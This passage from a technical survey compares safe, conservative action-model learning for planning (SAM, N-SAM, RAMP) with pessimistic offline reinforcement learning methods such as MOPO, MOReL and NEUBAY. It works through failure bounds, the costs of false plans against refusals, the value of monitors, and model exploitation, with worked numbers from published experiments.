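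A simple count shows why the limit on preconditions matters. Suppose an action has at most k preconditions. The learner lists every set of up to k literals and permits the action wherever at least one remaining set holds. If the action fails, every set that held in that state must be wrong, so each failure eliminates at least one set. The true set always survives. With F fluents, the number of failures for this action is therefore less than

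Σ C(F, i) · 2^i, for i from 0 to k

One successful demonstration reduces the number further, because it rules out every literal that was false at the time. For ten fluents, the limits are:

| Maximum preconditions k | Failures, no demonstration | Failures after one demonstration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 200 | 55 |
| 3 | 1,160 | 175 |

Wrong predictions about effects add at most one mistake per fluent, since each mistake reveals a new effect. But if an action works only under one exact combination of ten facts, the agent may fail 1,023 times before it succeeds, and with 30 facts it may fail more than a billion times.

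A limit on the number of failures doesn't limit the damage they cause. If the first failure destroys the robot, it doesn't matter that 174 more would have been enough.

A teacher who provides solution traces on demand makes the limit on preconditions unnecessary, and a conservative learner can learn from these traces instead of from failed actions. Whenever a complete planner finds no plan for a solvable problem, the teacher's solution must contain a step that the model wrongly forbids. SAM can make this mistake at most n + 1 times for an action with n parameter-bound fluents. In the lifted truck domain, the bound totals 11 requests for help, with no failed actions.

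### Agents that learn by experiment

Several current systems collect their own data. Benyamin, Mordoch and colleagues (2026), in *RAMP*, describe how some of them choose what to try:

- OLAM looks for a state and an action that would improve its model, plans a route to that state and tries the action there. GLIB does something similar where outcomes are random.
- ILM heads for the goal if its model offers a way there, and otherwise explores by random walks.
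- SK starts with a model in which every action is always possible and makes every fact true. It tries out the resulting plans and uses what happens to improve both its model and its policy.
- QACE+ allows for the actions themselves changing while it learns.

*ExoPredicator* (2025) presents a robot planner that already knows its own basic actions and learns how the outside world responds. It starts with one or two demonstrations, then gathers data by planning for training tasks, and acts at random when planning fails.

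RAMP combines reinforcement learning, action model learning and planning in numeric domains. In each episode, a planner looks for a plan using the action model that N-SAM* has learned so far. If it finds one, the agent executes it. Otherwise, the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO chooses the actions. N-SAM* and PPO then both train on the resulting trace, so PPO's exploration improves the action model and the planner's solutions improve PPO's policy. The researchers have called both RAMP and NOAM the first system to learn numeric action models online, but RAMP came first. It was introduced in Benyamin, Mordoch and colleagues (2025), *Integrating Reinforcement Learning, Action Model Learning, and Numeric Planning*.

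The 2026 paper tests RAMP on four domains in two sizes. The table gives the learned model's applicability recall and the share of training episodes in which the planner found a plan or ran out of its 60 seconds:

| Domain | Recall | Plan found | Timed out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counters, small | 96% | 97% | 1% |
| Counters, large | 99% | 97% | 2% |
| Sailing, small | 70% | 87% | 1% |
| Sailing, large | 85% | 85% | 7% |
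| Depot, small | 13% | 99.6% | 0.3% |
| Depot, large | 22% | 93% | 6% |
| Pogo, small | 68% | 57% | 37% |
| Pogo, large | 73% | 0.1% | 94% |

RAMP solved more problems than PPO alone in almost every case, and PPO solved none of the large Depot problems. On the large Pogo problems, where the planner nearly always timed out, the two did not differ significantly. RAMP's plans were usually much shorter, and in the 2025 experiments some were a hundred times shorter than those of the reinforcement learning baselines.

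In Depot, a model that permits only 13% of the possible actions yielded a plan in nearly every episode. This doesn't show how well the model would handle new goals, because each problem size had only 50 problems, all with the same goal, and the researchers measured success on the problems that RAMP was learning from. Each problem came up about 20 times over 1,000 episodes.

In these tests, as in NOAM's, attempting an impossible action leaves the state unchanged, so a failed action only wastes time. The guarantee covers only plans made with RAMP's safe model, not PPO's exploration.

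### A break-even calculation

Whether a looser model is worthwhile depends on what a failure costs. Let a solved problem be worth 1, a false plan cost c, and a "no plan" answer cost nothing. In the Rovers tests by Watted and colleagues with 50 traces, N-SAM solved 49% of problems with no false plans. SAM-SVM with the NUO heuristic solved 62% and returned false plans for 35%. The average values per problem are:

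- N-SAM: 0.49
- SAM-SVM: 0.62 − 0.35c

The two models are equally good at c = 0.13 / 0.35, or about 0.37. The looser model is better only if the loss from a false plan is less than 37% of the value of a solved problem.

The same comparison gives a break-even cost of about 14 in Depots, where SAM-SVM solves many more problems and has few false plans. In Farmland and Sailing, N-SAM is better at any cost because it also solves more problems. An operator therefore needs figures from their own domain.

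In Rovers, trying N-SAM's model first and then SAM-SVM's is better than using SAM-SVM alone, whatever the penalty c for a false plan. This hybrid solves 69% of problems and produces false plans for 28%, so it also beats N-SAM alone when c is below about 0.71.

SAM-SVM's other version, which slightly enlarges the convex hull, solved 81% of problems with no false plans. It seems better whatever the penalty for a false plan, but the test was too small to show that. If it actually produced false plans 3% of the time, its advantage over N-SAM would disappear at a penalty of about 11. At 15%, the upper limit if the test had only 20 different problems, the advantage would disappear at about 2.

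#### Refusing to act also has a cost

A hospital robot that finds no plan leaves a patient without insulin until someone else brings it. Suppose each "no plan" answer costs r. N-SAM gives this answer for 51% of the Rovers problems and SAM-SVM for 3%, so the break-even cost becomes

c = (0.13 + 0.48r) / 0.35

If r = 1, this is 1.74 instead of 0.37. Someone who sets r to zero assumes that another way to do the job is always available at no extra cost.

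However, Watted and colleagues point out that a robot's failure can damage equipment and be very expensive. A measured average can miss such failures when they are rare. If one false plan in 1,000 destroys a robot worth 10,000 deliveries, those failures add 10 to c, but a test with a few dozen false plans would probably not include one.

#### What a monitor is worth

A monitor lowers c by stopping some false plans before they do damage. Suppose damage costs 3 and an early stop costs 0.1 in wasted time. If the monitor stops a share q of false plans early enough, then

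c = 3(1 − q) + 0.1q

To bring c below 0.37, the monitor has to stop about 91% of false plans in time. If replanning then solves half of the stopped problems, and each solved problem is worth 1, stopping 77% is enough. With a good enough monitor, c can become negative, because a false plan followed by a successful repair is better than no plan.

Only stops that come before the damage count towards q, so q is zero in the tail lift example even though the monitor detects every failed load.

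### Using a monitor and a conservative model together

A plan made with a safe model should never produce a mismatch. If it does, an assumption is wrong. A sensor may have misread something, the log may lack an important fluent, or the world may have changed. The monitor detects the mismatch without identifying which assumption failed.

Replanning, the usual response, doesn't work here. Suppose the hospital robot's model has no fluent for the battery, and the robot doesn't move when told to drive. The recorded state is unchanged and SAM learns nothing from failures, so the planner returns the same drive action again. RAMP stops PPO from repeating an action that has failed in the same state, and a similar rule would break this loop. But the model still wouldn't capture that recharging helps. It is better to stop using the model until someone finds the cause.

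A conservative model can make experiments safer. Before trying an action that the model forbids, an agent can check that it has a guaranteed plan for getting home afterwards. It needs such a plan from its current state, in case the action fails and changes nothing, and from every state the action might produce if it succeeds.

This check would prevent the dead end with the tail lift. Once the truck is at B with 2 units of fuel, it has no guaranteed way home, so the agent shouldn't go there to find out whether loading works without the lift. It can run the same test with a package at A, where it can still fit the lift if the load fails. A lifted learner can then apply the result at B.

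The check will also forbid some harmless experiments, because a conservative model may not include a way back that exists. It can't help with an action that has never succeeded in the records, since that action could have almost any effect. Records of successes also don't show what happens when an action fails. A person still has to decide which actions can fail harmlessly, and leave the others to be learned from demonstrations.

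Where no failure is acceptable, the agent can pass each problem it can't solve to a human operator and learn from the operator's solution. Refusals are still a drawback, but each solution makes the model less restrictive, so refusals should become rarer as long as the problems stay similar.

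## How the method compares with pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible, usually by trial and error. Offline reinforcement learning instead uses only a fixed set of recorded transitions. It suits fields such as healthcare and driving, where trial and error can do harm. In the model-based version, the learner first fits a dynamics model, usually a neural network, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. It then optimises a policy inside that model.

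The dynamics model corresponds to a learned action model, and the policy optimiser to a planner. The two approaches share a weakness called model exploitation. As *RENEW* (2026) describes it, the optimiser finds transitions that the model gets wrong and uses them to earn high predicted returns that don't carry over to reality. The two-step delivery plan that leaves out the driving is an example from symbolic planning.

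### Why an optimiser picks overestimated actions

Suppose ten actions are all worth 100, and the model's prediction for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the ten predictions averages about 115, so an optimiser that picks the action with the highest prediction will pick one whose value is overestimated by about 15 on average. With 1,000 actions, the average overestimate is about 32.

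The problem is worse when some predictions are less reliable than others. Suppose nine actions are each worth 100, and the data cover them well, so the errors in their predicted values have a standard deviation of only 1. A tenth action is worth 90, but the data hardly include it, so its error has a standard deviation of 20. The tenth action has the highest predicted value 28% of the time, and in those cases its predicted value averages about 114.

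A pessimistic optimiser instead ranks actions by a cautious estimate. If it subtracts two standard deviations from each prediction, it picks the tenth action less than 1% of the time. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with learning by trial and error, where the usual strategy is to overrate uncertain actions so that the agent tries them and learns from the results. An offline learner gets no new results, so it would never correct an overestimate.

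*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains what pessimism gains. Let R(a) be the true value of action a, and R⁻(a) a lower bound on it. If a* is the best action and â is the one with the highest lower bound, then

R(a*) − R(â) ≤ R(a*) − R⁻(a*)

because R(â) ≥ R⁻(â) ≥ R⁻(a*). The loss depends only on how well the data cover the best action. With plain predictions, a large error on any action can cause a loss.

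Pessimism can also make an optimiser miss a good action. If the tenth action were worth 110, an optimiser using plain predictions would pick it about two-thirds of the time, and the pessimistic one only 7% of the time. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) leaves open whether pessimism is always better, and suggests that optimism may work better when the data seldom include good actions.

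### MOPO: a penalty for uncertainty

Two methods from 2020 brought pessimism into offline model-based learning. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward for each action:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) is an upper bound on the model's error when the agent takes action a in state s, and λ converts that error into lost reward. If this bound holds for every state and action, a policy's return in the penalised model never exceeds its true return. Yu and colleagues also prove that the learned policy does nearly as well as any policy that stays where the model is accurate.

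The theory sets λ = γ · r_max / (1 − γ), where r_max is the largest possible reward and γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, λ is 99. An error bound of 1% then leads to a penalty of 0.99, almost as large as the maximum reward for one step.

The program Yu and colleagues tested is less strict. It trains several neural networks that each predict a next state and a standard deviation, and it uses the largest standard deviation as u. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they leave λ for the user to choose.

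The penalty helped in some tests and hurt in others. In one, the data came from a simulated cheetah running, and the new task was to jump while running. MOPO scored 4,017, MBPO (the unpenalised method it extends) scored 2,971, and the best recorded episode scored 1,809. But for a hopping robot with partly expert data, MOPO scored 24 and MBPO 56, while imitating the data scored 112.

### MOReL: a halt state for the unknown

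*MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the learner can guarantee that the model's next-state probabilities are within a distance α of the true ones. Every unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it gets a reward of −κ at every step.

They prove that a policy's value in this pessimistic model exceeds its true value by at most

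2γR_max · α / (1 − γ)²

plus a term for errors in the distribution of starting states. R_max is the largest size of a reward, positive or negative. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and α = 0.01, the formula gives 198. All true values lie between −100 and 100, so this guarantees almost nothing. To reduce the limit to 1, α would have to be about 0.00005.

In practice, MOReL trains four networks and treats a pair as unknown if any two of them disagree by more than a chosen threshold. This can fail if all four make the same mistake. Suppose again that driving shuts the truck's door, but the operators always shut it first. The networks predict changes to the state, and no recorded drive changes the door, so all four may predict that an open door stays open. MOReL would then treat driving with the door open as known. SAM would forbid it, because "door shut" would still be a precondition.

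Even so, the safeguard worked well in simulation. Kidambi and colleagues report that their method had the best results in 12 of 20 tests on simulated robots. Learning was stable with the halt state, and the predicted return never substantially exceeded the real one. Without it, performance could fall sharply after a few hundred steps of policy improvement.

### Excluding an action or making it expensive

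SAM's exclusion of unproved actions resembles MOReL's halt state, since neither lets the optimiser benefit from an action that the data don't support. Both are forms of planning for the worst case, which Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, write as

max over π of min over m of J(π, m)

Here J(π, m) is the return of policy π under model m, and m ranges over the models that fit the data. If the return is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, a plan's worst-case return is 1 only if it reaches the goal under every model that fits the data. Those are the plans that a conservative action model accepts.

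MOPO's penalty is softer because a large enough predicted reward can outweigh it. Yu and colleagues see this as a possible advantage, since the policy can take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. But if the model overestimates the reward by enough, the policy will take risky steps without getting the reward the model predicted.

Even MOReL only attaches a bad outcome to unknown actions, so the size of the penalty matters. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar halt state with a reward of zero. In a task where every step has a negative reward, halting would give a higher total reward than continuing, so optimisation would favour policies that take unknown actions.

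The halt state also exists only in the model. If a real robot reaches an unknown state, its policy still outputs an action, whereas a planner with a safe action model can return "no plan". An engineer could run MOReL's disagreement test during operation and stop the robot when the test detects an unknown state-action pair, but this works only if stopping is safe.

### Errors over long plans

Safe action models predict each step exactly, so their plans can be any length. With approximate models, even small errors limit how far ahead an agent can safely plan. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calculates this limit for rewards between 0 and 1. If the model's next-state probabilities are off by at most δ, and ε is the largest tolerable reversal in how the model and reality rank two policies, the safe horizon is

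H = ½ · (1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ))

The horizon is 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter. For ε = 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model with 1% error is then safe for a horizon of 11 steps, and a horizon of 100 steps requires an error of about 0.01%.

The paper also proves that if every reversal counts, however small, almost any imperfect model is exploitable when the set of possible policies is rich enough. By this definition, a safe action model can be exploitable too. The hospital robot's model excludes the lift when the drawer is full, so it ranks the ramp above the lift even though the lift is better, but every plan still works. The definition counts missed opportunities and failures alike, so it can't show which of the two a model risks.

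### Reuse for new goals

Mordoch and colleagues say that the same safety concerns motivated offline reinforcement learning. They point out that an action model can serve many goals, while standard reinforcement learning trains for one reward function. The restriction to one reward function applies to the policy but less to the dynamics model. In the cheetah test, for example, Yu and colleagues reused recordings of running to learn jumping by assigning new rewards to the same transitions.

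The methods differ partly in computing time. For each new goal, a planner needs a new search, while an offline learner needs a new round of policy training. In one of Ni and colleagues' tests, policy training took 4.4 hours, after six hours spent training the dynamics models. A safe action model's guarantee also covers each new plan without a new error estimate.

### Exploitation in recent systems

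Newer learned dynamics models, often called world models, still have this problem. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trained a planner for a robot arm that moves a cube. When the arm missed the cube, one of the two world models predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway. A better search can't fix this, so the researchers ran the planner, collected its failures and retrained the world model on them. On the harder tasks, success rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with the model that made this error and from 66.6% to 84.8% with the other. A safe learner can't use this fix because it requires failed attempts.

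*Back on Track* (2026) restricts the search to actions close to those of an existing policy, and reports that this reduces exploitation without eliminating it. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a penalty like MOPO's to policies for real robots.

Short-range planning may need less protection against model errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual returns when a simulated two-link arm swung itself upright. The researchers attribute the small gap to a short planning horizon and to replanning at every step, but they checked only one task, with three training runs.

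### The case against pessimism

Ni and colleagues argue that offline learning doesn't always need explicit pessimism. Their method, NEUBAY, trains a policy to do well on average across 100 plausible models. The policy has a memory, so it can adapt as it learns how the real world behaves.

A choice between two slot machines illustrates the idea. The data cover only the first, which pays out half the time. A policy with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always plays the first machine. A policy that adapts briefly tries the second and then stays with whichever is better. If the second machine pays out 90% of the time, switching can gain up to 40 payouts in 100 plays. If it pays out 10% of the time, each try loses 0.4 payouts on average.

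This trade-off is worthwhile only if a failed attempt has minor consequences. NEUBAY explores after deployment, which is not allowed in Stern and Juba's setting. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest restoring the penalties where safety is critical.

They tested NEUBAY on 33 data sets from simulated control tasks. It achieved the best average score so far on seven, though only three of these improvements were statistically significant. On average, it scored below the best pessimistic model-based method in every benchmark group:

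| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic model-based method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (robot hand) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (navigation) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY was among the best methods on 10 of the 18 data sets with low quality or moderately broad coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 with narrow coverage. Records of careful operators who always work the same way are likely to have narrow coverage.

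Adding a penalty to NEUBAY is a fairer test of pessimism because everything else stays the same. On D4RL locomotion, a moderate penalty made almost no difference (80.4 instead of 80.1), while the strongest reduced the score to 57.4. In the four AntMaze tasks where NEUBAY scored above zero, every penalty cut the average from 43.2 to 12 or less. But in one hopping task, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The tasks that benefited most each needed a different penalty, so no single setting would have suited them all.

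Users who can't risk a failure would struggle to choose that setting. Ni and colleagues tuned two of NEUBAY's other settings for each data set by running the trained policies in the test environment. They say this is common practice, including for the methods they compare NEUBAY with. Anyone who can't do this should expect lower scores from both kinds of method, but SAM has no such settings to tune.

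NEUBAY also limits the optimiser to what the data support, by cutting off a simulated run when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the data. The cut-off mainly limits model error rather than penalising the run, because the learner still estimates the value of what would have come next.

#### Pessimism under another name

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, describe their method, PSPO, as free of pessimism. It samples from several plausible models and has no penalty for uncertainty, but it does have a penalty for departing from a reference policy μ. The best policy under this penalty has the form

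π(a | s) ∝ μ(a | s) · e^(Q(s, a)/α)

where Q(s, a) is the estimated value of the action and α is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference policy takes one of two actions 1% of the time, and the model overestimates that action's advantage as 5. With α = 1, the new policy takes it 60% of the time. If the reference policy never takes the action, the new policy never does either, however good it looks. That is a hard exclusion like SAM's.

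Lin and colleagues report better results than leading methods on standard benchmarks. They prove that their procedure converges under certain conditions, but this doesn't show that the models are right. PSPO gives more weight to models that agree with its current value estimates, so if those estimates are too high, it may favour a model that shares the error.

### Why the proof does not carry over

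SAM's safety proof starts from a finite list of possible preconditions. N-SAM has infinitely many candidates, but because they are all linear inequalities, the convex hull is the region where every candidate that fits the data permits the action. In both cases, the possible form of the true model is known, so the learner can compute where all the remaining candidates agree.

Ordinary neural networks that fit the same data can make almost any prediction elsewhere, so an agent that required all of them to agree could use only the recorded state-action pairs. MOReL's four networks and NEUBAY's 100 are a small sample of those that fit the data. Their agreement is evidence that a prediction is right, but the true model may be unlike any of them.

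An extra assumption could restore a proof. Suppose an engineer knows that changing the state and action by some amount changes the next state by at most twice that amount. The engineer can then use each recorded result to predict the next state to within 0.1 for any state and action within 0.05 of the recorded one. But covering all combinations of ten quantities between 0 and 1 this closely would take at least ten billion records. By contrast, ten extra fluents add only 20 literals to a ground action's list of possible preconditions.

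Neural methods work better when SAM's assumptions are false. If packages slip off in one load in ten and the log includes the failures, MOPO's networks can learn that the result varies, and the penalty discourages loading. SAM cannot represent this risk. Neural models can also learn from camera images, while SAM needs someone to supply the fluents.

A robot could use offline reinforcement learning for movements such as gripping and a safe action model to order its tasks. But the action model's guarantee would then depend on the movements succeeding. If each grip works 98% of the time, a plan with 20 grips succeeds about 67% of the time, even if the action model is otherwise correct.
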